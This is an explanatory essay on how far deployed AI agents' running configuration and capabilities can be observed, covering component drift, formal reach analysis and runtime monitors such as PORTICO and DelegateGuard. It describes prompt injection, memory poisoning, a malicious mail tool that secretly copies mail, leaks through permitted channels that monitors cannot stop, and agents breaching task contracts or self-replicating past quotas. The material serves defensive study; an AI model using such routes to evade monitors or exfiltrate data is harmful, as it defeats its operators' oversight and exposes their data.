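# How far the running configuration and abilities of deployed AI agents can be observed

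## The parts of a deployed agent and how they change

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent more fully as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of a task over many turns, makes plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or messaging other agents. The ability to change its surroundings separates an agent from a chatbot, and it means an agent can make a mistaken payment as well as write bad text.

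Before deploying an agent, an organisation normally reviews it and approves a specific set of components. A component is anything that shapes what the agent does or can do: the model, its instructions, a tool, a data source, memory, a credential, a rule, a child agent (one that another agent calls on for part of a job) or the underlying infrastructure. The approved configuration is the recorded set of components that the agent may run with at a given time. The running configuration is the set it actually runs with at that time, recorded or not. The two should match on the day of approval, but several organisations maintain the components, and each can change its own without asking the others.

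### An invented example: the invoice agent

The accounts department of an invented company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent has ten components.

| Component | Purpose | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Reads text and proposes the next step | Model provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for handling invoices | The company |
| Tool: read invoices | Opens incoming invoices | The company |
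| Tool: search the ledger | Finds matching orders and past payments | The company |
| Tool: draft payments | Prepares a payment for a person to release | The company |
| Tool: send mail | Writes to colleagues about an invoice | An outside company |
| Memory store | Keeps notes on suppliers between runs | Cloud company |
| Accounting credential | Opens the invoices, the ledger and the payment drafts | The company |
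| Mail credential | Allows sending from the accounts mailbox | The company |
| Mail rule | Blocks mail to addresses outside the company | The company |

The mail tool in the example sits on a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A credential is a secret, such as a key or a token, that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request and what they may do. To keep the example small, the ten components don't include the machines or the program that connects the other components, although these are components too.

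### One request, step by step

Suppose an invoice for €4,200 arrives. Before the model does anything, the program around it, called the harness or runtime, gathers text for it to read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what this text may include: the state of the current session, the chat history, user preferences, long-term memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills (a skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of work). The invoice agent's model therefore receives one long document containing the company's instructions, old notes about this supplier, descriptions of four tools, and the new task.

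According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application asks each tool server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each. The application merges the lists and makes them available to the model. So the model's information about the mail tool is whatever the outside company wrote in the description.

Next the model proposes a tool call, giving a tool's name and some arguments. For example, it might propose searching the ledger for a particular supplier and amount. The search doesn't run until the harness has checked the proposal against any rules it enforces, found the right server and sent the call with the credential attached. The credential determines what the agent can reach, but it may never appear in the text the model reads. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the isolated environment where the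 agent's code runs holds only a placeholder, according to the company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* post on vaults. The real key replaces the placeholder at the network boundary, and only on requests to domains the customer has allowed.

The ledger search returns a matching order. The harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. It might now propose a payment draft, and after that an email to the colleague who ordered the goods. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no further tool call.

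### Who runs the parts

The table lists the typical operator of each part, but the operator can differ between deployments. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. The harness and the session log of every model call, tool call and result then belong to the model provider, whereas a company that writes its own harness keeps both.

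The model can also reach the customer through a cloud host that did not make it, and hosts differ in what they disclose. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) compared how model providers and hosts disclose changes to the models they serve. They found that Together AI stated the reduced numerical precision at which it served the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq served the same model without disclosing its precision. Precision can affect a model's behaviour, so the model's name alone does not fully describe what the customer is using.

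Tool servers can be remote, running on their operator's platform, or local, running on the same machine as the application. A local server's code may well be a package downloaded from a public registry rather than written in-house.

Sources also differ in how they divide an agent into parts. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes modeling an application as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and points where a human must approve, with prompts, skills and memory as internal settings of the agent. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes a stored bundle of model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills, with a version number that goes up whenever an update changes the bundle. The customer attaches memory stores and credentials separately, when a session starts, so an invoice agent built this way could stay at version 7 while its notes and both of its credentials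 changed. The customer can also override the model, prompt or tools for a single session without changing the stored agent. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) reviewed software configuration management, AI governance, platforms for operating language models, and agent frameworks, and concluded that none of the four provides a common configuration model for all the parts of an agentic system with their revisions and dependencies.

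Two widely used cryptographic tools help identify a component. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so even a one-character edit changes it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Replicate, another model host, identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, and a valid signature shows whose key signed it, but neither shows that the file is harmless.

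### How the parts change after approval

An agent's model can change while its name in the configuration file stays the same, so outsiders can easily assume that the model is fixed. The name is often an alias, a label that the provider can point at a newer model. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. A customer who used that alias throughout would have run a succession of different models without changing the configuration file. Providers also offer identifiers for fixed versions, but only two of the nine providers in the study published a central list showing which version each alias currently pointed to.

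An agent can also change considerably while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which lowered the score on one coding-related evaluation by 3%. Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.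 All three changes went through the company's normal channels, and the prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, yet Anthropic's own use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

Prompt edits can bypass review. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Its maker, xAI, called the change unauthorised in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI also said it would publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

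Tool operators decide when their tools change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server alter its tool list at any time. An application can subscribe to notices of these changes if the server supports them, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice arrives. Its documentation recommends that applications also request the list again at intervals. Even an up-to-date list covers only names, descriptions and input formats, so the code behind a tool can change without changing the list.

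In a real case similar to that of the invoice agent's mail tool, an unknown party published a package called postmark-mcp, which posed as a tool server from the e-mail company Postmark. According to Postmark, which was not involved, the impostor built up trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly sent a blind copy of users' e-mails to an outside server. A public database of malicious packages listed it on 26 September 2025, in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). If the invented company installed such an update and its mail rule checked the address in the agent's proposed call, the rule would allow a message addressed to a colleague. The tool server would then add the blind copy, so the mail would leave the company even though the rule was still in force and working as designed.

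A credential's permissions can widen without any change to the credential itself. Google long treated certain keys as harmless identifiers that developers could place in public web pages, for instance to display a map. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that when someone enabled Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same cloud project, the old key could also access Gemini, with no warning to the developer who had published it. The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a November 2025 archive of public web pages. One belonged to Google and, according to Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But Then Gemini Changed the Rules*, had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed. Google has since made Gemini reject unrestricted keys, and Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege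 Escalation Issue* gives September 2026 as the deadline for rejecting standard keys altogether. Similarly, if an administrator extends the role of the invoice agent's accounting credential from drafting payments to releasing them, the key and any hash of it stay the same.

Memory changes through ordinary use, without anyone editing it. In Anthropic's service, the agent can write to an attached memory store by default. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that hostile text in a web page or a user's message may lead the agent to save a malicious note, which later sessions then read as trusted memory. For the invoice agent, the hostile text could be a line in a supplier's PDF about new bank details. The service keeps every version of every note, so a reviewer could find the bad one later. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* post describes "dreaming", in which the service reorganises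 an agent's memory between sessions. The customer chooses whether a person reviews these changes before they take effect.

Child agents are perhaps the oddest case, because they may not exist yet when the reviewers do their work. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* distinguishes predefined agents, which the customer creates and lists in advance, from inline agents, which the running agent defines when it hands out work and which the service does not save as agents. Under the newest multi-agent setting, inline agents are on unless the customer turns them off. An inline agent uses its parent's model, tools and tool servers, and can use the session's credentials. Given 40 invoices, the invoice agent could split them among several inline agents, each with instructions that no person had read and access to both credentials.

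*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that can run code may also rewrite itself by adding new functions, modifying its own prompt or creating tools that persist. Most enterprise agents in use at the time of writing, it adds, did not have unconstrained code execution. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose to limit this kind of growth with a written specification of permitted changes (for example, at most three extra copies of a research agent), which separate software enforces. They have built a prototype but do not intend it for production use.

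Six months after approving the invoice agent, someone in the accounts department might reasonably wonder whether it is still the agent they approved. To establish what it is running now, they would have to find any drift from the approved configuration, in parts that four different organisations may control. They would also have to establish what the agent could do with those parts, which is its exercisable capability. This includes things the agent has never done, so even a perfect record of every payment it drafted and every email it sent would not be enough to determine it.

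## What an agent could do as it is now set up

The potential reach of a set of components, such as those of the invoice agent, is everything they could do in combination without guardrails. A guardrail is a restriction that is actually enforced, such as a deny rule, a network limit or a quota. Exercisable capability is the part of potential reach that the guardrails in force still allow, whether or not the agent ever uses it.

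### Skill, permissions, role and behaviour

What an agent can do depends on its tools and credentials as well as its model's skill. An AI system's "capability" usually means the skill, which benchmarks measure. But a mediocre model with a credential for releasing payments can empty an account by mistake, which a brilliant model with no tools can't do. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of agents that do security work, notes that what such an agent can do often depends less on the model alone than on what its tools let it inspect, execute and query.

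Permissions better indicate what an agent could do, but each is a setting in one system, and many abilities depend on more than one system. If the accounting credential permits releasing payments but no tool can send a release request, the agent can't release payments. Conversely, an agent might be able to send ledger data outside the organization even though no administrator granted a specific permission to do so. That ability would come from one permission in the ledger and another in the mail system, which different people may manage.

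The agent's role is the job the company gave it, here processing invoices, and the system prompt usually states it. The model can depart from its prompt, particularly after reading hostile text, so a sentence in the prompt is not a guardrail. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, planted an attacker's instructions in material that two small open models read while working on a delegated task. In 45 trials per model, one model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and the other 44 times.

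Observed behaviour covers only what an agent did with the inputs it received. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent can access, leak and pass on, regardless of its intended purpose or observed behaviour.

Knowing what an agent could do does not settle what it ought to be able to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates technical capability and access permission from the authority that current evidence justifies. In one example, a company has tested a trading agent under normal market conditions when the market is severely disrupted. The agent has the same model, tools and credentials as the day before, but the evidence no longer justifies letting it trade alone.

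### Campbell's formal version

Campbell (2026), in *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, puts potential reach and exercisable capability into set notation. Let S be a set of components, and let reach(S) be everything they could do together if nothing restricted them. Adding components never removes anything from reach, so if S is contained in S′, then reach(S) is contained in reach(S′). A combination can also reach more than its parts:

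reach(S ∪ T) ⊇ reach(S) ∪ reach(T)

The left side is sometimes strictly larger, and those are the interesting cases. (A rule is a component too, but reach ignores restrictions, so adding a rule takes nothing away here.)

A second function, effective_reach(S; G), gives the exercisable capability, which is what the components S can still do under the guardrails G. It always lies within reach(S), and adding a guardrail never enlarges it. Campbell compares it with the policy limits P, meaning what the organisation allows the agent to be able to do, whether or not anything enforces those limits. The alarm goes off when effective_reach contains something outside P. Campbell reports no experiment with this theoretical model, and assumes that someone can write down P and compute a decent approximation of reach.

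Campbell does not specify how to compute reach. One candidate method comes from Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), and *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) defines it compactly. Abilities are items in a finite list, connected by arcs. Each arc has a set of preconditions and a set of effects, and it fires only when all of its preconditions are present. To find what a starting set of abilities can reach, one adds the effects of every arc that can fire and repeats until a round adds nothing new. The procedure always stops because the list is finite.

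For the invoice agent, four of the ten components are enough to show how it works.

| Round | Newly reachable | Because these are present |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ledger search, accounting credential, mail tool, mail credential | The company installed them |
| 1 | Ledger entries in the conversation | Ledger search, accounting credential |
| 1 | Mail to any address | Mail tool, mail credential |
| 2 | Ledger entries outside the company | Ledger entries in the conversation, mail to any address |
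| 3 | Nothing | |

If the company removes any one of the four starting components, the entry in round 2 never appears. Neither the ledger components nor the mail components can produce it alone, so the two groups can reach more together than they can separately.

The mail rule narrows "mail to any address" to "mail to colleagues", so the arc in round 2 can't fire. Sending ledger data outside is then no longer part of the agent's exercisable capability, though it remains in its potential reach. If an administrator suspends the rule from two o'clock to three to sort out a delivery problem, the agent can send ledger data to anyone for that hour, even though its tools, model and both credentials haven't changed. If no invoice happens to prompt such an email, the activity records for that hour will look like those for any other.

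So a statement of exercisable capability needs a time attached to it. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives two useful measures for this. The instantaneous cut counts the links open between two parts of a system at one moment, and the temporal cut counts the distinct links open at any moment during a period. If the company suspends its mail rule for one hour every week, the instantaneous cut between the ledger and the outside world is zero for 167 of the week's 168 hours, but the temporal cut for the week is one.

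Campbell computes the alarm condition on the approved configuration B, as effective_reach(B; G). This suits Campbell's purpose of catching dangerous combinations of changes that reviewers approved one at a time, and a separate comparison of component lists handles differences between B and the running configuration E. But the agent's actual abilities are effective_reach(E; G), which can differ greatly from effective_reach(B; G). For example, after a malicious update like the one to postmark-mcp, effective_reach(E; G) includes sending ledger data outside the company, but effective_reach(B; G) does not, because B lists the harmless mail tool. G should likewise contain the restrictions that actually hold and omit any that exist only in a settings file.

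### Hard cases

A credential that the agent has never used still counts towards its exercisable capability, as long as the credential has not expired and the agent has some way to use it. For example, the mail credential might allow both reading the accounts mailbox and sending from it. If the mail tool can only send, the agent cannot read the mailbox, although the outside company that runs the tool might be able to. If the agent also has a tool that can make arbitrary requests with that credential, it can read the mailbox, even if it never does.

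A tool that the model operates badly is harder to classify. Suppose the company replaces the ledger search with a tool that accepts raw database queries, and the current model gets the syntax wrong nineteen times out of twenty. The agent can run such queries, since it sometimes succeeds. Even if it had never succeeded in testing, a successful query might still be possible, because a language model samples each word from a probability distribution. Unless the settings cut off unlikely words, every continuation has at least a tiny chance. Nearly any call that the tool would accept therefore occurs in some possible run, so the definition hardly depends on the model's skill.

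This definition probably gives the right result for security, because a provider can put a better model behind the same name, and a hostile document can contain the exact query for the model to copy. Santra and colleagues also built working exploits for ten flaws in real agents, and several needed no decision by the model, so its skill was irrelevant. The definition is much less helpful when the model has to work out what to do. If the agent has a tool for running code against the accounting software, it "can" exploit a flaw in that software that nobody has discovered yet, in the sense that some sequence of words would do it. Whether a particular model would ever find that sequence depends on its skill, which one has to test.

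A shell is a tool that runs whatever command it receives. It is a single entry in a list of tools, but it can do nearly everything that the account it runs under can do. Takashita inventoried a coding agent's tools from inside a session. Only 30% of the tools were visible at the start, yet every class of effect in the inventory was already within reach because the shell was available. With every named tool for an effect removed, 5 of the 10 effects were still reachable through the shell. The inventory covered one agent and used one person's classification of effects, so the fraction will vary, but the reason for it applies to any agent with a shell. If the invoice agent had a shell with open network access, the mail rule would hardly matter, since the agent could upload the ledger without sending mail.

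An agent can do some things only with the help of a second agent. Suppose the company also runs a supplier-relations agent that may write to suppliers but can't open the ledger. Neither agent can send ledger data outside by itself, but the two can do it together if the invoice agent can message the other one. Spera proves that, in general, two agents may together reach a forbidden ability that neither can reach alone. The answer to "What can this agent do?" therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent. Where two agents can exchange messages, the cautious choice is to compute the reach of both together.

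A child agent with the same tools and credentials as its parent adds no new kind of effect, because it starts with the same set of components. However, copies can defeat guardrails that count actions. If a quota allows twenty emails per agent, ten copies can send two hundred. Takashita also treats copying as a branching process. If each agent asks to start b more and the harness approves each request with probability p, then each agent has pb children on average. If the approval rate is below 1/b, the agents eventually die out without intervention. Above that rate, occasional refusals don't reliably stop the growth, and Takashita concludes that only a fixed total budget contains it.

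### Bounds from below and from above

"The agent can do X" means that at least one possible run, with the present components and guardrails, includes X. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, call capability existential for this reason, and contrast it with reliability, which makes a demand on every event in the run that the agent actually carries out. A single run that includes X proves that the agent can do X. No finite number of runs without X proves that it can't. This gives the following picture:

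what observed runs include ⊆ exercisable capability ⊆ what a sound analysis of the configuration allows

If an agent sends no email to outside addresses in a thousand independent runs, one can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. This limit on frequency assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. An attacker who can write the text of an invoice can choose an input unlike them, and needs only one run to succeed.

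The lower bound also goes out of date. A run in March shows what the agent could do with March's configuration. If the company has since revoked the credential that the run used, the run is not evidence of what the agent can do today, so only runs under the current E and G count toward the bound.

The upper bound depends on how accurately the analysis describes each component, and the descriptions supplied with tools are not accurate enough. Santra and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which 10% to 13% of MCP tool descriptions diverged from the tools' code. Their example is a weather tool that returns a forecast but also reads a credentials file and sends its contents out in a web request. An analysis based on that tool's description would underestimate what the agent could do, so it would not give an upper bound.

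Santra and colleagues therefore work from the source code. Their program, ACaM, separates an agent's code from the channels through which data passes, such as files, shared variables and network calls. It labels each channel public, internal or secret, then follows secret data from tool to tool until another pass finds nothing new. In their running example, one tool fetches news and leaves its access key in a shared variable, and another sends that variable's contents to a service that stores user preferences. Each tool looks harmless on its own, but together they send the key to a service that doesn't need it. ACaM uses a language model to help interpret the code, but the model's output can't override facts established by conventional analysis. ACaM labels code it can't resolve "unknown", which a reader should treat as a warning.

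The researchers tested ACaM on 43 real agents. On the 24 they had annotated by hand, its list of capability properties scored 98.3% on macro-F1, which combines the share of true properties found with the share of findings that are true. When the researchers planted leaks that ran through several tools, ACaM's reconstructions scored 0.980 on average, against 0.903 for the best method using only a language model. In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths to running code or exposing credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each exists in the code.

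These results are strong but leave out a lot. ACaM reads Python source before deployment and doesn't cover remote tools whose code is unavailable, code that changes itself after deployment, or code written to defeat analysis. The invoice agent's mail tool runs on another company's server, so an upper bound on what the agent could do has to assume that the tool may do anything its credential and network connection permit. Formal proofs also depend on assumptions. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against installed rules and whose core functions have machine-checked proofs. Its analysis of what could happen still assumes that its models of tool results and human reviewers' actions include every execution it draws conclusions about.

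### Why no algorithm gives the exact answer in every case

An upper bound on what an agent could do may be far too large, so the exact set would be better. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can compute the exact set in general, even for systems much simpler than an AI agent.

A computer system can be described by a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell holds the rights that the subject has to the object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of operations, which may add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. A right leaks when a command adds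 it to a cell that didn't already hold it. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

The proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each tape cell the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell the machine is reading. Each machine move becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine moves past the used part of the tape, the command also creates a new subject.

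The right that stands for the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever reaches its final state, so it is also undecidable whether a right leaks in such a table.

A computer can still confirm a leak by trying every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on. If a leak exists, this search will eventually find it. No similar procedure is guaranteed to finish when the task is to confirm that there is no leak. Observed runs have the same limitation, since one example proves that an agent has an ability, but repeated failure to find an example doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

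Harrison and colleagues noted that their theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving a particular system safe, or from finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, although they thought such systems unrealistic. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed to decide it grows exponentially. Any real computer has finite resources, so the question is decidable for it in principle, though not necessarily easy to decide.

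A better-behaved restriction appeared in the same year. According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security one can decide in time proportional to its size. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out this approach as the take-grant model. It represents a system as a graph, with subjects and objects as points and rights as labels on the arrows between them. Four rules change the graph:

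- A subject with the "take" right over something can take any right which that thing holds.
- A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right which the subject itself holds.
- A subject can create a new point, with any rights over it.
- A subject can remove rights from its own arrows.

One party can then acquire a given right to another if and only if suitable chains of take and grant arrows connect them. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects may create new points without limit. For example, if the invoice agent had the take right over a treasury agent that can release payments, it could acquire the power to release payments, and the algorithm would detect this from the starting graph. The check is fast because the model is crude. A subject with the grant right can pass on any right it holds, and the rules cannot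 allow some rights to be passed on but not others, as real permission systems routinely do.

The harder problem returns when a tool can run arbitrary code. Suppose a tool performs a long calculation and uploads the ledger if the calculation ever finishes. The upload can happen only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Exercisable capability is easier to determine when the agent has complete freedom. An agent that can write any script, with access to the ledger and an open network, can upload the ledger because a very short script does it. The difficult cases are those where the code is long and written by somebody else, or runs under partial restrictions. Spera's procedure also assumes a finite list of abilities fixed in advance, which does not hold for an agent that can add tools to itself.

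### Over-approximating, or keeping the set small

One practical response is to overestimate what the agent can do. An analyst can assume that a shell or an unreadable remote tool can do everything its account and network allow. The estimate will include abilities that no run could use, which someone has to spend time reviewing, but it won't omit a real one if the assumptions hold. Takashita compared this approach with a list of forbidden strings by planting eight forbidden paths in a trading application. A check of which parts of the program could call which others caught all eight, and the list caught two. Takashita built the application and the checker and also planted the faults, so the test shows that the method can work but is weaker evidence of how it would do on other people's code.

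The other approach is to restrict the agent until the set of actions it can take is small and known. The system refuses every action by default and sends each tool call through a reference monitor, a program between the model and its tools that allows or refuses each request. The analyst then needs to understand the monitor and its list of permissions, and can worry much less about what the model might try to do. This works only if the agent has no way around the monitor.

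*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes such a monitor for coding agents, called PORTICO, which also revokes permissions. Before a task starts, someone supplies a contract that lists the files and tools the agent may use from the beginning, the further permissions it may request, the events that end them, and the actions forbidden throughout.

In the paper's example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it asks to read some packaging notes, PORTICO refuses because nothing in the contract covers them. When it asks for a second source file that the change also affects, the contract allows it, so PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that kind of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, and any later call that uses it fails before having any effect.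 The model can't extend or end a permission by declaring the subtask finished, because PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes four sets of actions, each contained in the one before. Available actions have a tool installed for them, and reachable actions also have a target the runtime can access. Admissible actions are those the contract allows now or might allow after a request, and executable actions are those that would succeed now. At a single moment, exercisable capability corresponds to the executable set. Over a whole task it is closer to the admissible set, because the agent can request and receive more permissions. Revoking permissions keeps the executable set small at each moment, but a generous contract still allows many actions over the whole task.

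In 85 runs that tempted the agent with forbidden resources, PORTICO let no forbidden action through. With full access, the agent broke the contract in every run, and under an ordinary sandbox it did so in 86% of them. PORTICO's result is less impressive than it looks because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden. A comparison with a second monitor, which issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them, is more informative. After the subtask had ended, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to reuse a permission, while the other monitor allowed all 10. In six further cases where the reuse would have written to a file, PORTICO stopped all six writes and the other monitor stopped none.

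Agents complete fewer tasks under the restriction. On coding tasks that needed temporary access to extra files, the agent finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. With the starting permissions alone and no way to ask for more, it finished 21%. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks and the monitor without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and some models didn't ask for a new one. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract, which could be a bigger problem than the unfinished tasks for a company with hundreds of agents.

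PORTICO's guarantees cover only calls that pass through it. For shell commands, it tries to identify the files, network addresses and other effects involved, and a command it can't classify needs explicit approval or fails. This is sensible because nobody can predict the effects of shell commands in general, but it removes much of the convenience of having a shell.

DelegateGuard applies similar ideas to agents that hand work to other agents. Each permission specifies its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data and operations involved, the permitted destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A child agent's permission can only be narrower than its parent's, and cancelling the parent's also cancels the child's. In 45 attacked workflows with a live model, Tran-Truong and colleagues counted leaks in 38 without DelegateGuard's monitor and in 9 with it. The agents still completed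 all 45 legitimate tasks, and in a separate measurement each check took one or two microseconds.

All nine remaining leaks went through a code-review comment that the agent had permission to post and that outsiders could read. The paper proves that no monitor of this type could have stopped them. A monitor that checks only the sender, the category of data and the destination must treat a harmless comment and a comment containing a secret in the same way. The company would face the same problem if it let the invoice agent send payment confirmations to suppliers, because a confirmation can also contain ledger entries. A monitor that checked the content and blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

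The other weak point is the first agent's starting permission, which someone has to write. In a further set of 45 attacks, none succeeded when this permission was minimal. The researchers then added a single external address to it, of the kind someone might include for convenience, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, with the monitor unchanged.

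## Drift from the approved configuration

Any estimate of what an agent could do starts from a list of its components, and the list an organisation has to hand is usually the approved one. Component drift is a difference between that list and the components the agent is actually running with. With B for the approved configuration and E for the running configuration, the drift at time t is their symmetric difference:

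D(t) = E(t) △ B(t) = (E(t) \ B(t)) ∪ (B(t) \ E(t))

The first bracket contains components that are running without approval, and the second contains approved components that are not running. Suppose the company approved version 3 of the invoice agent's mail tool, but the outside company that operates the tool has since moved to version 4, and an administrator has suspended the mail rule. Then E \ B contains version 4, and B \ E contains version 3 and the mail rule. A replaced component counts twice, as both an extra component and a missing one.

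This notation comes from Campbell, who sets B \ E aside on the grounds that missing components don't expand what an agent can do. The suspended mail rule is a counterexample, because without it the agent can do more, and a monitor that watched only E \ B would miss the change.

Both sets are indexed by time because both change. When the company approves a better ledger search, B changes on the day of approval and E changes on the day somebody installs it. Between those days, D is not empty even though everyone has followed the rules. A monitor has to allow for that delay, or it will report every planned upgrade as drift.

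### Kinds of change

Not every change to an agent is component drift, and some changes that matter a great deal leave D empty.

| Kind of change | Example | Is D empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved change | The company approves and installs a better ledger search | Yes, once the new tool is running |
| Component drift | A developer edits the system prompt without approval | No |
| Compositional drift | The company approves ledger access in March and outside mail in June, and together they breach its policy on financial data | It can be |
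| Runtime-only drift | The agent writes itself a script and keeps using it, and nothing the monitor reads records it | No, but the monitor finds nothing |
| Change in behaviour alone | Invoices in an unfamiliar layout make the agent pick the wrong order more often | Yes |

Compositional drift occurs when approved changes combine to breach the policy limits P. Campbell also describes a transitive form, in which the dangerous combination appears in a child agent that inherited permissions from its parent. The people who approved those permissions may never have looked at the child agent.

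Whether drift counts as runtime-only depends on what the monitor reads. A monitor that reads only the list of installed tools can't detect an agent's new script, but the machine's record of running programs may show it. If it does, the change is runtime-only drift for that monitor but ordinary component drift for one that reads both sources.

If an agent's behaviour changes but its components don't, comparing the components with the approved configuration won't reveal the change, and there is no component to restore to its approved version. Someone has to notice the change by observing what the agent does.

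### Recording what was approved

Computing D requires a machine-readable record of B. Campbell proposes a signed manifest that lists the agent's tools, permissions, data sources, policies, rights to delegate, and infrastructure. Each approved change produces a new signed version. An accompanying approval history records, for each change, the version it was meant for and what the reviewers understood it to allow. A later reviewer can use this history to check whether anyone considered two permissions together.

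*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, published in August 2026, divides the record more finely. Every prompt, tool, model and policy has its own numbered revisions, which nobody can alter. A release baseline is a list of exact revisions. If it specifies revision 4 of the system prompt, editing the prompt creates revision 5, but the baseline still points to revision 4. Anyone can later reconstruct what the reviewers approved, even if every component has changed.

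A quicker way to detect a change is to compare hashes. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source library, published in May 2026, that does this for an agent's definition. The library writes a fixed set of fields in a canonical form, with the same order and spacing every time, so that equal definitions always produce identical text. It then hashes that text. If the new hash matches the approved one, the check ends. Otherwise, the library looks up the approved definition and reports which fields differ, such as the system prompt or the fourth tool.

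KYA stores every version of the definition and never overwrites one. Even a rollback creates a new version by copying the old one. Each version has two timestamps, one from the clock of whoever made the change and one from the database. A large gap between them may mean that the pipeline was slow, a clock was wrong, or somebody backdated the change.

The result depends on which fields go into the hash. A hash of every field would change whenever a usage counter went up, so Quadri leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details. The hash covers 18 fields that bear on policy (the printed list has 19), including the system prompt, the model, the allowed and denied tools, the access level, the agents it may delegate to and the required degree of human oversight. No field records credentials or the contents of memory, so giving the invoice agent's accounting credential a wider role would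 leave the hash unchanged unless someone also updated the declared access level.

Quadri lists three kinds of drift that the hash does not cover: a provider changes the model behind an unchanged name, a tool starts returning different data, or the collection of documents that the agent searches changes. The paper calls the first of these behavioural drift, but the model is a component, so this is component drift that the customer's record fails to show. The distinction matters because a customer who knows that the model changed can ask for the old one back.

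The hash check compares one declared definition with another. A separate KYA log comes closer to checking the running agent, though only for human oversight. At each run, it records both the configured and the actual degree of oversight. If an agent is configured for a mixture of human and automatic decisions but runs without a person 90% of the time, the log records the mismatch, while the hash stays the same. Quadri ran the versioning and drift functions on four database systems, and they passed on all four. These tests confirm that the software works, but they don't measure how much real drift the chosen fields would catch.

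### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program, so users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Similar lists exist for AI models and their training data. These lists don't usually record what an agent is allowed to do with its components. A list of packages might show that an agent includes a mail library, but not whether it can email outsiders without approval.

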